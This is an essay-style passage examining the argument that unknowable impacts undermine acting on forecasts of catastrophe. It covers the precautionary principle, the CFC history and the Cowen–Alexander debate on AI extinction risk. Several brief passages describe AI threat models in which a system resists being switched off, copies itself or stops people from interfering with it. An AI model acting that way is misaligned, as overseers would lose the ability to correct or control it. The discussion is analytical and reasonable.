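# Unknowable future impacts as an argument against acting on forecasts of catastrophe

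## What the argument claims and what precaution means

The argument from unknowable impacts is that forecasts of catastrophe should not guide action, because nobody can list in advance everything that a new technology, law or ban will lead to. A forecast of catastrophe is a claim, with or without a probability, that some course of action may lead to very large and lasting harm. An unknowable impact is a consequence that nobody could have identified beforehand, however carefully they looked.

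Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They say society should hold back a novel chemical or crop because nobody can know what it will do. Both arguments have appeared in disputes over climate policy, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. The two sides disagree about precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before anyone has established that it will occur.

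### The argument in steps

Few people who argue this way set out every premise. A full version would run as follows.

1. Any large choice will have some consequences that nobody can identify beforehand.
2. A forecast of catastrophe covers only consequences that somebody has identified.
3. So every forecast of catastrophe is incomplete.
4. The consequences that a forecast leaves out could outweigh the ones it covers.
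5. A forecast gives no reason to act if the consequences it leaves out could outweigh the ones it covers.
6. So forecasts of catastrophe should not guide action.
7. If forecasts of catastrophe should not guide action, there is no good reason to hold back.
8. So we should go ahead.

This chain contains three separate conclusions: that forecasts are incomplete (step 3), that they should not guide action (step 6), and that we should go ahead (step 8). Speakers often establish only the first and then talk as if they had established all three.

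It is hard to deny that forecasts are incomplete. Weather forecasts, clinical trials and company budgets are incomplete too, and people act on all of them. A patient who takes a drug tested in a five-year trial knows that the trial could not have revealed an effect that appears after thirty years, but she takes the drug because the trial is the best information she has.

The claim that forecasts should not guide action depends on step 5, which is far too strong as stated. In any choice, unidentified consequences could outweigh the identified ones. If that possibility were enough to cancel a reason for acting, no forecast would support any action, not even a forecast that a new technology will cure diseases or make people richer. A defender can make the weaker claim that in some cases the unidentified consequences are large compared with the identified ones, and nothing indicates whether they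 are good or bad overall. This claim is serious, but it has to be argued case by case, and it will probably be more convincing about the state of the world in a century than about whether a particular dam will hold next spring.

Going ahead is also a large choice with unknowable impacts, so it needs a further reason. According to the symmetry objection, unknowable impacts count against a precaution as much as against the forecast or activity it responds to, so they cannot by themselves favour either. One possible reply is a presumption of liberty, on which people may do as they like until others show good grounds to stop them. Step 5 does not rule out this presumption, because it is not a forecast, but the presumption does not depend on unknowability either. Another possible reply is that most past inventions turned out well. This reply is better, but it weakens the argument, because anyone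 who makes it claims to know something about how unforeseeable effects generally turn out.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

People can lack knowledge of the future in several ways, and the argument concerns only one of them. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. An insurer with decades of car accident records is close to this position. Under *uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under *unawareness*, nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* draws the same distinctions, as does the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in a 2001 volume of case histories about hazards that regulators were slow to deal with. Both call unawareness "ignorance".

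The difference matters because the tools for deciding under uncertainty stop working under unawareness. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. The lake might also recover unaided, or die whatever anyone does. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

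Treating the lake could then end at −17, with the lake dead and the animals harmed, while leaving it alone could end no lower than −12. Under the maximin rule, one chooses the option with the least bad worst case, which here is leaving the lake alone. Under another rule, minimax regret, one compares each option with the best choice in the same circumstances and chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Treating the lake falls short by at most 5 and leaving it alone by at most 7, so one would treat it. Writers on precaution have defended both rules, which lead to opposite choices in this case.

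Hansson's case is one of uncertainty. The two rules give different results, but both can be applied because the list of outcomes is complete. Without a complete list, neither can be applied, because a consequence that nobody has thought of cannot be scored.

So a person who says that the chance of some disaster might be 1% or 30% has described uncertainty about the likelihood of a disaster that has already been identified. Disagreement among experts about that number is a reason to doubt the number, but it is not evidence that unknowable impacts exist on either side.

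Some surprising impacts could have been known in advance. The European Environment Agency distinguishes society-wide ignorance from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not. Its example is MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed to offer a simple way to avoid the pollution from leaded petrol. The regulators who approved it drew on expertise about engines, combustion and air, and largely disregarded its effects on groundwater, where it persists and gives the water a bad taste and smell. Information about these effects was available, so a better inquiry would have caught them.

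Research can also turn unawareness into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk, but not always. A Canadian model of how fish species interact became less predictable as its builders added more biological data. Intensive study of falling bird populations around the Great Lakes kept raising new questions about the cause. This weakens the case for waiting until we know more, whether that means delaying a technology or delaying its regulation.

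### Chlorofluorocarbons

The standard example of an unknowable impact is the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists first made them as refrigerants in 1928. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* recounts that the chemists designed them to react with nothing. This made them safer than earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous when they leak.

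In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected significant amounts of CFCs in the atmosphere. The chemist F. Sherwood Rowland heard of the finding and asked what would happen to the CFCs. He and Mario Molina published an answer in 1974. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them safe to use in kitchens but also lets them survive long enough to drift thirty kilometres up, into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from most of that light.

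According to the European Environment Agency, nobody appreciated even the possibility of an ozone hole before 1974. This was unawareness in the strict sense, and it lasted through more than four decades of growing CFC use. Even a very thorough inquiry in 1928 probably could not have found the problem, because so little was known about the chemistry of the stratosphere. It is less clear whether such an inquiry could have found it by the late 1960s.

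After 1974 there was a named harm with a mechanism behind it, but nobody knew how large the harm would be or had confirmed that it was happening. Governments began to act at that stage. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979. Confirmation came only in 1985, when Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe losses of ozone over Antarctica, which they had found during work with other purposes. A satellite programme dedicated to monitoring stratospheric ozone had detected the depletion earlier, but its analysts had set the readings aside as suspect. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production. Chipperfield describes the ozone layer as showing the first signs of recovery, with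 a return to its earlier state likely around 2050 to 2060.

The substitutes also caused harm. Some of the first, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons, contained chlorine and still destroyed ozone, though less of it. The European Environment Agency thinks that regulators tolerated them too readily because they compared well with the originals. The hydrofluorocarbons that came next contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The 1987 treaty did not restrict them, and governments did not agree to cut them back until 2016, in an amendment signed in Kigali.

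Both CFCs and their replacements had unexpected effects, but those of the replacements were easier to foresee. Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, so a chemist in 1987 had good reason to suspect that hydrofluorocarbons, their close relatives, would too. The warming from hydrofluorocarbons was therefore more neglected than unknowable.

In 1978 nobody could tell what the replacements for CFCs would do, but that was a poor reason to oppose the American ban on spraying them. The substitutes did much less damage to ozone. The CFCs were mostly stronger greenhouse gases than the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced them, so the switch helped the climate too. This is one case, and people tell it because the warning proved correct. It shows only that a remedy with unforeseen harms can still be much better than no remedy.

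### Two wordings of the precautionary principle

A precautionary principle is any rule under which serious possible harm can justify precaution without full scientific proof. The most quoted of its many versions is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

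In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) covers any activity that raises threats of harm to human health or the environment. It calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and for a full examination of the alternatives, including doing nothing. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

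The philosopher Neil Manson found that such rules share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe and build on in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Every version has a *damage condition*, which describes the harm that triggers the rule; a *knowledge condition*, which sets how much anyone must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm; and a *remedy*, which may be anything from a ban to money for research into alternatives. The two wordings differ on all three.

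| Wording | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat exists; full certainty is not needed | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat exists; some causal links may be unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

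Manson also describes an extreme version, the "catastrophe principle", whose knowledge condition is met if catastrophe is merely possible. He objects that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe.

The Rio version requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a polluter who takes no measures complies with it, as long as he does not give scientific uncertainty as his excuse. The Wingspread version does impose a duty, but they find every part of it vague, including what counts as a threat of harm. If the slightest suspicion is enough, every risky activity qualifies, and such suspicions have often been wrong. For example, people long believed that forest fires always damage the environment, and ecologists now think otherwise. If a threat requires solid evidence, the rule does not apply in the uncertain cases for which its supporters wanted it. The philosopher David Resnik tries to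 find a middle position with a rule that requires reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously, even if it is very unlikely to come about.

Turner and Hartzell raise another difficulty, which is how to choose a precaution when impacts are unknowable. A precautionary measure can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or preparing to repair it afterwards. Choosing well among these requires understanding how the activity causes the harm, but the rule applies when that understanding is missing. People who know less about a danger have less reason to be confident in any particular measure.

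Strictly read, neither wording covers impacts that nobody has identified, because both begin from a threat that somebody must be able to describe. Such impacts become relevant through Wingspread's burden of proof, which the Science and Environmental Health Network explains as requiring those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness. Nobody can vouch that an activity has no effects beyond those people have thought of. If proponents must literally do so, every novel activity fails the test, and so does every novel precaution proposed in its place.

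### Precaution from a forecast and precaution from ignorance

The American aerosol ban of 1978 rested on a specific forecast. Rowland and Molina had said what would happen and by what mechanism, so other chemists could check them, and a good refutation would have removed the case for the ban. The European Environment Agency accepts that it is "in no way precautionary" to go on restricting a substance once thorough research shows that the worry about it is unfounded. Hans Jonas, a German philosopher and an early advocate of precaution, also had forecasts in mind when he proposed giving the prophecy of doom greater heed than the prophecy of bliss. His proposal applies only once someone has made a forecast. Turner and Hartzell note that he does not say how much greater the heed should be.

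Precaution from ignorance means taking care because some surprise is likely, without naming a specific harm. David Gee argues in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) that precaution matters most when people know little about something compared with what they don't know, as with new technologies.

Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a hostile review of the agency's case histories, attacks this idea. The reviewer agrees that governments should act on well-founded warnings, and that they waited far too long in cases such as asbestos, but objects to extending this to dangers that nobody knows about or has reason to suspect. Almost every invention since fire and the wheel has had unforeseen effects, many of them harmful, so a rule against anything that might conceivably cause harm would permit hardly any action. Many surprises are also welcome, as when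 aspirin turned out to be more useful than anyone had foreseen.

This point is decisive against a rule that appeals only to ignorance. Ignorance is everywhere, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which activities to stop. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that guarding against unknown outcomes seems impossible, but it suggests looking at properties that people can observe in advance, namely whether a substance is new, persists, builds up in living things, or spreads across the globe. It reports that Swedish chemicals policy uses persistence and accumulation as stand-ins for harms that nobody has yet identified.

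Novelty is a weak reason for precaution, since a replacement is usually new as well. Persistence is a better one because it shows how long people would have to live with a mistake. It does not show that a substance will do harm, and a persistent substance might equally have lasting benefits that nobody expected. But if a short-lived chemical turns out badly, its makers can stop production and the problem fades, and if it turns out well, they can make more. A chemical that lasts a century may also turn out well, but if it turns out badly, it cannot be recalled. That is a reason to prefer the short-lived chemical even if good and bad surprises seem equally likely.

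A test of how hard a step is to undo would have singled out CFCs at the start, because their inventors wanted inert chemicals, which break down slowly. The test also applies to remedies. Most of the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs break down much faster, which counts in their favour, and a proposed ban can also be judged by how hard it would be to undo.

### An invented example

Suppose a precaution costs 4 and reduces the chance of losing 1,000 from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from 20 to 10, so the expected net gain is 6 after the precaution's cost. This calculation includes only effects that somebody has identified.

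Suppose first that the unknown effects average zero, because every unforeseen benefit of the precaution is matched by an equally likely unforeseen harm of the same size. Adding them then leaves the 6 unchanged, and the precaution is worth taking.

A more sceptical person may refuse to average. For all she knows, unknown effects could shift the comparison by anything from −50 to +50, and she has no grounds for favouring any value in that range, or even for treating them all as equally likely. The net value of the precaution then lies somewhere between −44 and 56. Because it could be a loss or a gain, she has no case for taking the precaution or for forgoing it. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

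To conclude from this that the activity should go ahead, someone has to claim that the unknown effects count against the precaution by more than 6 on average. That may well be true, perhaps because restrictions tend to have worse hidden harms than the things they restrict. But anyone who claims this must give a reason, and that reason will be evidence about effects that, on their own premises, nobody knows anything about. An opponent of the activity who claims that the unknown effects support the precaution must also give a reason.

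The size of the known stakes matters too. If the possible loss rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and everything else stays the same, the precaution saves 10,000 on average, for a net gain of 9,996. Unknown effects of up to 50 either way would leave that gain between 9,946 and 10,046, so they no longer affect the choice. A critic could reply that larger choices have larger unknown effects, so the 50 should have grown too. That may be right, but how much it should grow depends on the particular case and can't be worked out from the fact that forecasts are incomplete.

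## Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander on the unpredictability of AI

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world, and that we should go ahead with it. His post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, was aimed at people who think advanced AI carries a high existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, replied on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

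Cowen's argument resembles the full chain in the previous section, with added premises. Some of his reasons for going ahead with AI have nothing to do with unknowability, and Alexander mostly doesn't address those.

### Cowen's premises

Cowen begins by saying that for his whole life, Americans have lived in relative safety in a world their country dominated, and no truly radical technology has arrived. In his view, AI is ending this technological stability, and the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance too. He thinks hardly anyone alive is prepared to live in what he calls "moving" history.

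Cowen argues that no one is good at predicting the long-term or even medium-term results of a radical technology, although people can predict the short term imperfectly. He says nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped give the world the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen leaves open whether the press should be blamed for those writings, and says he would still choose to have it "in a heartbeat".

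Cowen concludes that the right response to forecasts of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is quite unlikely. He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine. He advises against rebutting the forecasters on their own terms, because arguing at length gives people the illusion that the future is predictable.

He also argues that people who keep talking about the future from a blank slate grow more and more pessimistic. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society holds together. At some point, he says, one's inner Hayekian or Popperian has to take over. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could gather the knowledge scattered through a society. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth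 of knowledge, an idea that David Deutsch later used against forecasts of catastrophe.

Cowen then considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that the calm period will end soon whatever anyone decides about AI, so we should ask whether we get something in return for the upheaval. He argues that AI would make intelligence more freely available and could help against other existential risks. It might also prolong American dominance, whereas waiting could leave the world with a "more Chinese" version of the problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation when governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization. He also wonders whether a civilisation that lacks the confidence to face more intelligence would survive anyway. He concludes that we should "take the plunge".

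| Claim in Cowen's argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of AI | Unknowability, with fire and printing as evidence |
| Extinction is one distant scenario among many | Unknowability |
| Long discussion of the future makes people too pessimistic | Psychology |
| The calm period will end with or without AI | A forecast about technology and world politics |
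| AI will bring large benefits | A forecast about technology |
| Waiting would help China, and no international agreement is available | A forecast about world politics |
| The good will considerably outweigh the bad | A forecast, apparently from the record of past inventions |

The claims about benefits and China don't depend on what Cowen says about unknowability. They are ordinary reasons to build a technology: it will do a lot of good, and a rival will build it if we don't. But they are also forecasts, and some are about the medium term, which Cowen says no one predicts well.

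If people become more alarmed the longer they talk, whatever the facts, they should discount some of the alarm they feel after a long discussion. But the fact that destruction is easy is also a reason to expect it, since a complicated society can fail in more ways than it can work. People may also be biased the other way. Cowen himself says most of us cannot truly imagine living through a historic upheaval, which could make us too calm about one.

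### Alexander's three readings

Alexander calls inferring safety from total uncertainty the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". He says that people for years applied it to human-level AI, arguing that it must be far off because nobody knew when it would come. He points out that since 2017, AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

Alexander says that he would normally answer the strongest version of an opponent's case, but he cannot tell what it is here, so he offers three readings of Cowen. He tests them on a hypothetical case in which astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what the ship will do, but they would not conclude that it was harmless.

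On one reading, Cowen is relying on a low base rate, which is the frequency of an event in similar past cases. Things very rarely kill all of humanity, so it would take strong evidence to make extinction likely, and there is none in such an uncertain situation. Alexander answers that neither alien starships nor AI that surpasses humans has a base rate. The rate is near 0% if one counts the major inventions since agriculture, since there have been about a hundred and none killed everyone, but near 100% if one counts the times a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one in human ancestry, which happened about a dozen times and wiped out the earlier species each time. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, call this exchange "reference class tennis".

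Both of these classes are weak. Most major inventions could not have killed everyone even if people had tried, so only a few of the hundred are real tests. In some of the dozen successions, one population may have slowly turned into another without wiping anyone out. Alexander doesn't need his class to be sound, because he offers it only to show that a base rate depends on the choice of class, which somebody has to defend. Defending that choice means asking whether AI systems will act on their own goals, copy themselves, or resist being switched off. If they will do none of these things, they belong with inventions like the printing press. So anyone who wants to rely on the record of past inventions has to discuss the technical details of AI, which Cowen tells his readers not to be drawn into.

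Alexander's next reading is that there are many possible futures, perhaps a hundred, and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is about 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium. They might have died long ago, or want only to settle on Venus. But anyone could make the chance of a massacre as low as they liked by thinking of more stories, so something is wrong with the method. It gives every story the same weight, although some are more likely or more specific than others.

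This objection weakens Cowen's point about "specific scenarios". Suppose there are 300 detailed stories about AI, each with a chance of one in 300, and 90 of them end with everyone dead. Each story is very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is 30%. Many different stories could end in extinction, so it isn't a specific scenario in this sense. Similarly, a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict her moves but can predict that she will win. Cowen could reply that nobody knows how many of the 300 stories end badly, or whether AI will be anyone's opponent. That may be right, but then he has no basis for calling extinction distant either.

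On the last reading, a danger that nobody has proved gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors found no studies of human-to-human transmission and told people there was no evidence for it, though there was no evidence against it either. Without proof either way, he says, one has to make a best guess. This reading is the least fair to Cowen, who says outright that existential risk from AI is possible and has funded research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

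### Putting a number on ignorance

Alexander then asks Cowen to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Alexander's own estimate is 33%, so he expects that humanity will probably survive, but he says a good outcome would not show that Cowen's reasoning was sound. Cowen says only that the risk is a "distant possibility", and Alexander complains that this could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. He suspects that the phrase lets Cowen admit the risk and dismiss it at the same time.

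He also proposes giving a 50% probability to a claim you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", which uses two words he made up. Anyone who gives another figure must be drawing on some information, and should say what it is. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favor any of them.

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI considers two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The principle gives each a probability of 1/2. If she considers three outcomes instead (catastrophe, great improvement, and a world much like today's), the probability of catastrophe falls to 1/3, although she has learned nothing. If she divides catastrophe into accidents and deliberate misuse, and leaves "no catastrophe"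 whole, the total probability of catastrophe is 2/3.

The rule of assigning 50% to every yes-or-no question gives contradictory probabilities when applied to several questions at once, even if yes and no seem the natural way to divide the possibilities. "The starship is friendly", "the starship is hostile" and "the starship is empty" would each get 50%, but these outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to 150%. The rule seems harmless for bloxors because nobody knows how being greeblic relates to anything else, but people know much more about what a catastrophe would involve.

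Alexander objected to the hundred scenarios because the result depended on how someone had divided them up, and his own rule has the same defect. This does little harm to his case, because his 33% does not come from the rule or from a division into three outcomes. He needs the rule only to stop Cowen from deriving a low number from ignorance, and the weaker claim that ignorance supports no particular number would be enough for that. The weaker claim would count equally against anyone who cited ignorance in support of a high number. Alexander would also still need an argument for 33%, and he gives none in the post beyond saying that he has thought about the question a lot.

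In 2023 Alexander mentioned a survey by Katja Grace in which the typical AI researcher seemed to put the risk at 5% to 10%. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites newer results from Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to extinction or to similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. These figures show that the worry is common among experts. They would not sway Cowen much, because he claims that no one can predict such things, and on that view averaging many researchers' guesses does not produce a reliable forecast.

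A person can also decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe and still worry about it. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the writer dismisses the extinction percentages that circulate among AI developers because they have no framework behind them, and adds that the people who quote them mostly know little about the fields from which they expect disaster. He still takes the warnings seriously, because developers are quickly advancing a technology that acts far faster than people and often does things its developers did not intend. His position is closer to agnosticism than Cowen's, because he doesn't use a word like "distant" in place of a probability.

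### The missing premise about stasis

Alexander quotes Cowen at length but leaves out the passage about the plane, the end of the calm period, the benefits and China. A reader who saw only Alexander's post would think that Cowen went straight from "no one can foresee those futures" to "we should take the plunge". An online newspaper reprinted Cowen's post as Cowen (2023), and its editor read it differently, introducing it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped".

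With the missing passage restored, Cowen's argument is better than the fallacy of concluding that AI is safe because it is unpredictable. He says that every available path is unpredictable, so unpredictability is no reason to prefer the path without AI. This symmetry objection works against anyone who wants to stop AI merely because nobody knows what it will do.

The argument that the world will change anyway doesn't work against someone who wants to go more slowly, because some ways it could change may be more dangerous than others. A traveller who has to fly sooner or later can still ask an engineer to inspect the plane first. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes something of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One reply available to Cowen was that delay would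 help China and that no agreement was possible. But this is a claim about what governments will do, and it has to be judged by evidence about governments.

Alexander touches on inevitability at the end of his post. Cowen had written that we designed or tolerated our decentralised society so that we could take the plunge. Alexander calls this nonsense and says that American society is superb at strangling innovation. He jokes that AI is at last a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators can solve. The point behind the joke is reasonable, because if regulation can hold back useful technologies for decades, as people who share Cowen's politics often complain, it could presumably hold back AI to some extent as well.

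Other writers have started from agnosticism about scenarios and reached a different conclusion from Cowen's. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has two premises: AI is likely to change life more in a short time than anything since our species began, and rapid change is hard to steer when many powerful parties want different things. The result could therefore be terrible for people. The author takes no view on where the danger would come from and gives no probability. He wants governments and AI companies that respond well to surprises, a deep understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law. Cowen would accept the premise about radical change. Since the argument shows only that disaster is possible, it can justify measures that have little downside or are worth having anyway, but it can't settle whether to slow AI development.

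The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) goes further and argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. The columnist starts from nearly the same premise as Cowen but reaches the opposite conclusion. However, his real reasons for delay are that the harm could be huge and would be hard to contain, and each of those claims is itself a forecast about AI.

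### Whether the good will outweigh the bad

Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, though he also claims that no one can predict the effects of radical technologies. These views can be reconciled if he expects new technologies to turn out well in general without knowing what any of them will do, just as an investor can expect the stock market to rise over thirty years without knowing which companies will do well.

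This is coherent, but it implies that only the details of AI's effects are unpredictable. Cowen's opponents can then also make a general prediction without knowing the details, for instance that people will lose control of things more intelligent than themselves. In a 2006 paper on consequentialism, Cowen argued that unforeseeable effects do not cancel the reason to pursue large foreseeable benefits, and the same reasoning should apply to large foreseeable harms.

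The record of past inventions also comes from a species that survived them. If each of a hundred major inventions had carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, the probability of surviving all of them would have been about 0.6%. If each had carried a 0.1% chance, it would have been about 90%. For an outside observer, humanity's survival would therefore favor the lower figure by a factor of about 150. But if any invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back, so people who do look back will find no extinctions under either figure.

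Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Some of the evidence probably still counts, because a world that ran a 5% risk a hundred times would also have had many narrower escapes than ours has, and no invention has yet killed most of humanity. The problem also affects only extinction, so it gives no reason to doubt that the printing press did more good than harm.

The philosopher Justin Weinberg raised a different difficulty in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, which is that calling AI as unpredictable as fire or the printing press is itself a bold prediction. He added that even if the prediction is true, speculation need not be pointless, and past speculation may show what people are good at foreseeing. He credited a *Popular Mechanics* writer who described life in 2000 back in 1950 with anticipating, in some form, video calls and easy-to-clean fabrics, although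 the writer assumed that housewives would still do the cleaning. A reader objected that this was too generous, since the writer had also predicted plastic dishes that melt down the drain and living rooms washable with a hose. Weinberg conceded that people may be as bad at predicting technology as they are at predicting society.

### Remote effects and immediate mechanisms

Cowen's historical examples all concern remote effects. The printing press led to Lenin's writings only through centuries of choices by authors, readers and governments, which nobody in 1450 could have foreseen. Nobody in 1950 could have predicted how nuclear power would affect politics over the following century, but an engineer could have warned that a particular reactor design might melt down. She would have been foolish to keep quiet just because the long-term effects were unknowable.

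Many arguments about AI extinction resemble the engineer's warning more than a prophecy about the effects of printing. According to these arguments, a system with certain abilities and goals would try to stop people from interfering with it soon after it was built. This might be false, but Cowen's examples don't show that it is. He accepts that people can predict the short term to some degree. If the danger would appear within months of a system's creation, people have to examine the proposed mechanism to find out whether the danger is real.

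One weakness of the comparison is that the engineer knew the physics of her reactor and could test its parts, whereas the AI systems in the most alarming forecasts did not exist in 2023. A long chain of reasoning about an unbuilt machine may be no more reliable than one about the future of society. Cowen seems to have had this in mind when he made fun of nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts from LessWrong. His doubt is reasonable for such arguments, but weaker for a short one whose steps researchers can test on existing systems. How much of his scepticism is justified will depend on what the tests find, and should change as the systems do.

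### Cowen's forecasts and his market challenge

By 2026 Cowen was making confident forecasts about AI himself. At a conference in New York in May, he said that it "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to a description of the talk on the blog New Savanna (2026), he expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on annual economic growth to a rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. That would shorten the time the economy takes to double from about 35 years to about 28. The figure is oddly exact for someone who thinks that nobody can predict the medium-term results of radical technologies. He could reply that these are short-term forecasts. He could also reply that economists understand how bottlenecks work, but then he would be making the kind of argument that he declined to have about extinction.

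He has also kept the premise that nobody can stop the technology. In August 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He did not rule out a financial bubble, or that one or more of the large AI companies could go bankrupt. But he expects the foundations of AI to last, just as Amazon, eBay and Google continued to grow after the dot-com crash.

Cowen's main challenge to the worriers now concerns their investments. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he answers Tom Chivers, who had said he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it kills everyone. On that view, betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and would be pointless if everyone died. Cowen recommends puts, contracts that pay out if prices fall below a set level. A worrier could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year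 on puts that pay only in a severe crash and keep the rest of her money in shares. He says most bad scenarios pass through stages of great alarm, so she could collect well before the end. Few worriers do this, and he suggests that deep down they sense AI won't be so bad.

This tests whether people believe their own forecasts. It can't show whether the forecasts are true, and it introduces a forecast of Cowen's own, that AI catastrophes mostly give investors time to cash in. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* makes two objections. The threats involve uncertainty rather than risk, so neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price them. And nobody can insure against extinction, because no insurer would be left to pay. Milder dangers do affect prices. Shares in the security company CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months, helped by fears of AI-enabled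 hacking. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. One would expect such advice from people who think that AI will be extremely powerful.

Whether the puts make sense depends on how much warning there would be. Suppose puts that pay $250,000 in a crash cost $5,000, a fair price if the chance of a crash is 2% a year. Someone who thinks AI adds a further 1% chance of catastrophe each year should value them at $7,500 if every AI catastrophe begins with a crash she can profit from. If only one in ten does, they are worth only $5,250 to her. She would also collect the extra money only when a catastrophe was coming, so she might not have long to spend it.

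## Martin Rees's forecast for civilisation and David Deutsch's reply

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees guessed that civilisation had about an even chance of surviving to 2100. The physicist David Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nobody can know such odds, because the future depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. He took the argument from Karl Popper, whom Cowen invoked only in passing when he dismissed forecasts of AI catastrophe. Deutsch sets the argument out at length and uses it against precaution as well as forecasts.

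### Rees's even odds

Rees worried mostly about things people might soon learn to do. He thought biological weapons capable of destroying civilisation would become so easy to make that nobody could keep them from terrorists, or even from a single malevolent person. A genetically modified microbe might escape from a laboratory and start an incurable pandemic. Intelligent robots and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms) might be worse in the long run. He also thought physics experiments could conceivably be dangerous. Some people had suggested that a particle accelerator might destabilise empty space and destroy the universe.

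The total risk can be high even if each of these disasters is unlikely. Rees compared the situation to Russian roulette because people run the risk again each time one of these fields advances, and they need to be unlucky only once. Even odds over the 97 years to 2100 correspond to a steady risk of about 0.7% a year. Someone who plays Russian roulette four times with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each turn, has a similar overall chance of surviving (48%).

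Deutsch takes Rees to mean that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving. But in Edge's *What are you optimistic about?* Rees described his guess as a 50% chance of reaching 2100 "without a disastrous setback". This forecast is much less gloomy, because civilisation could recover from a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people. Deutsch's reading is understandable, since Edge gives the book's subtitle as *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Rees added that many of his colleagues thought a catastrophe more likely than he did.

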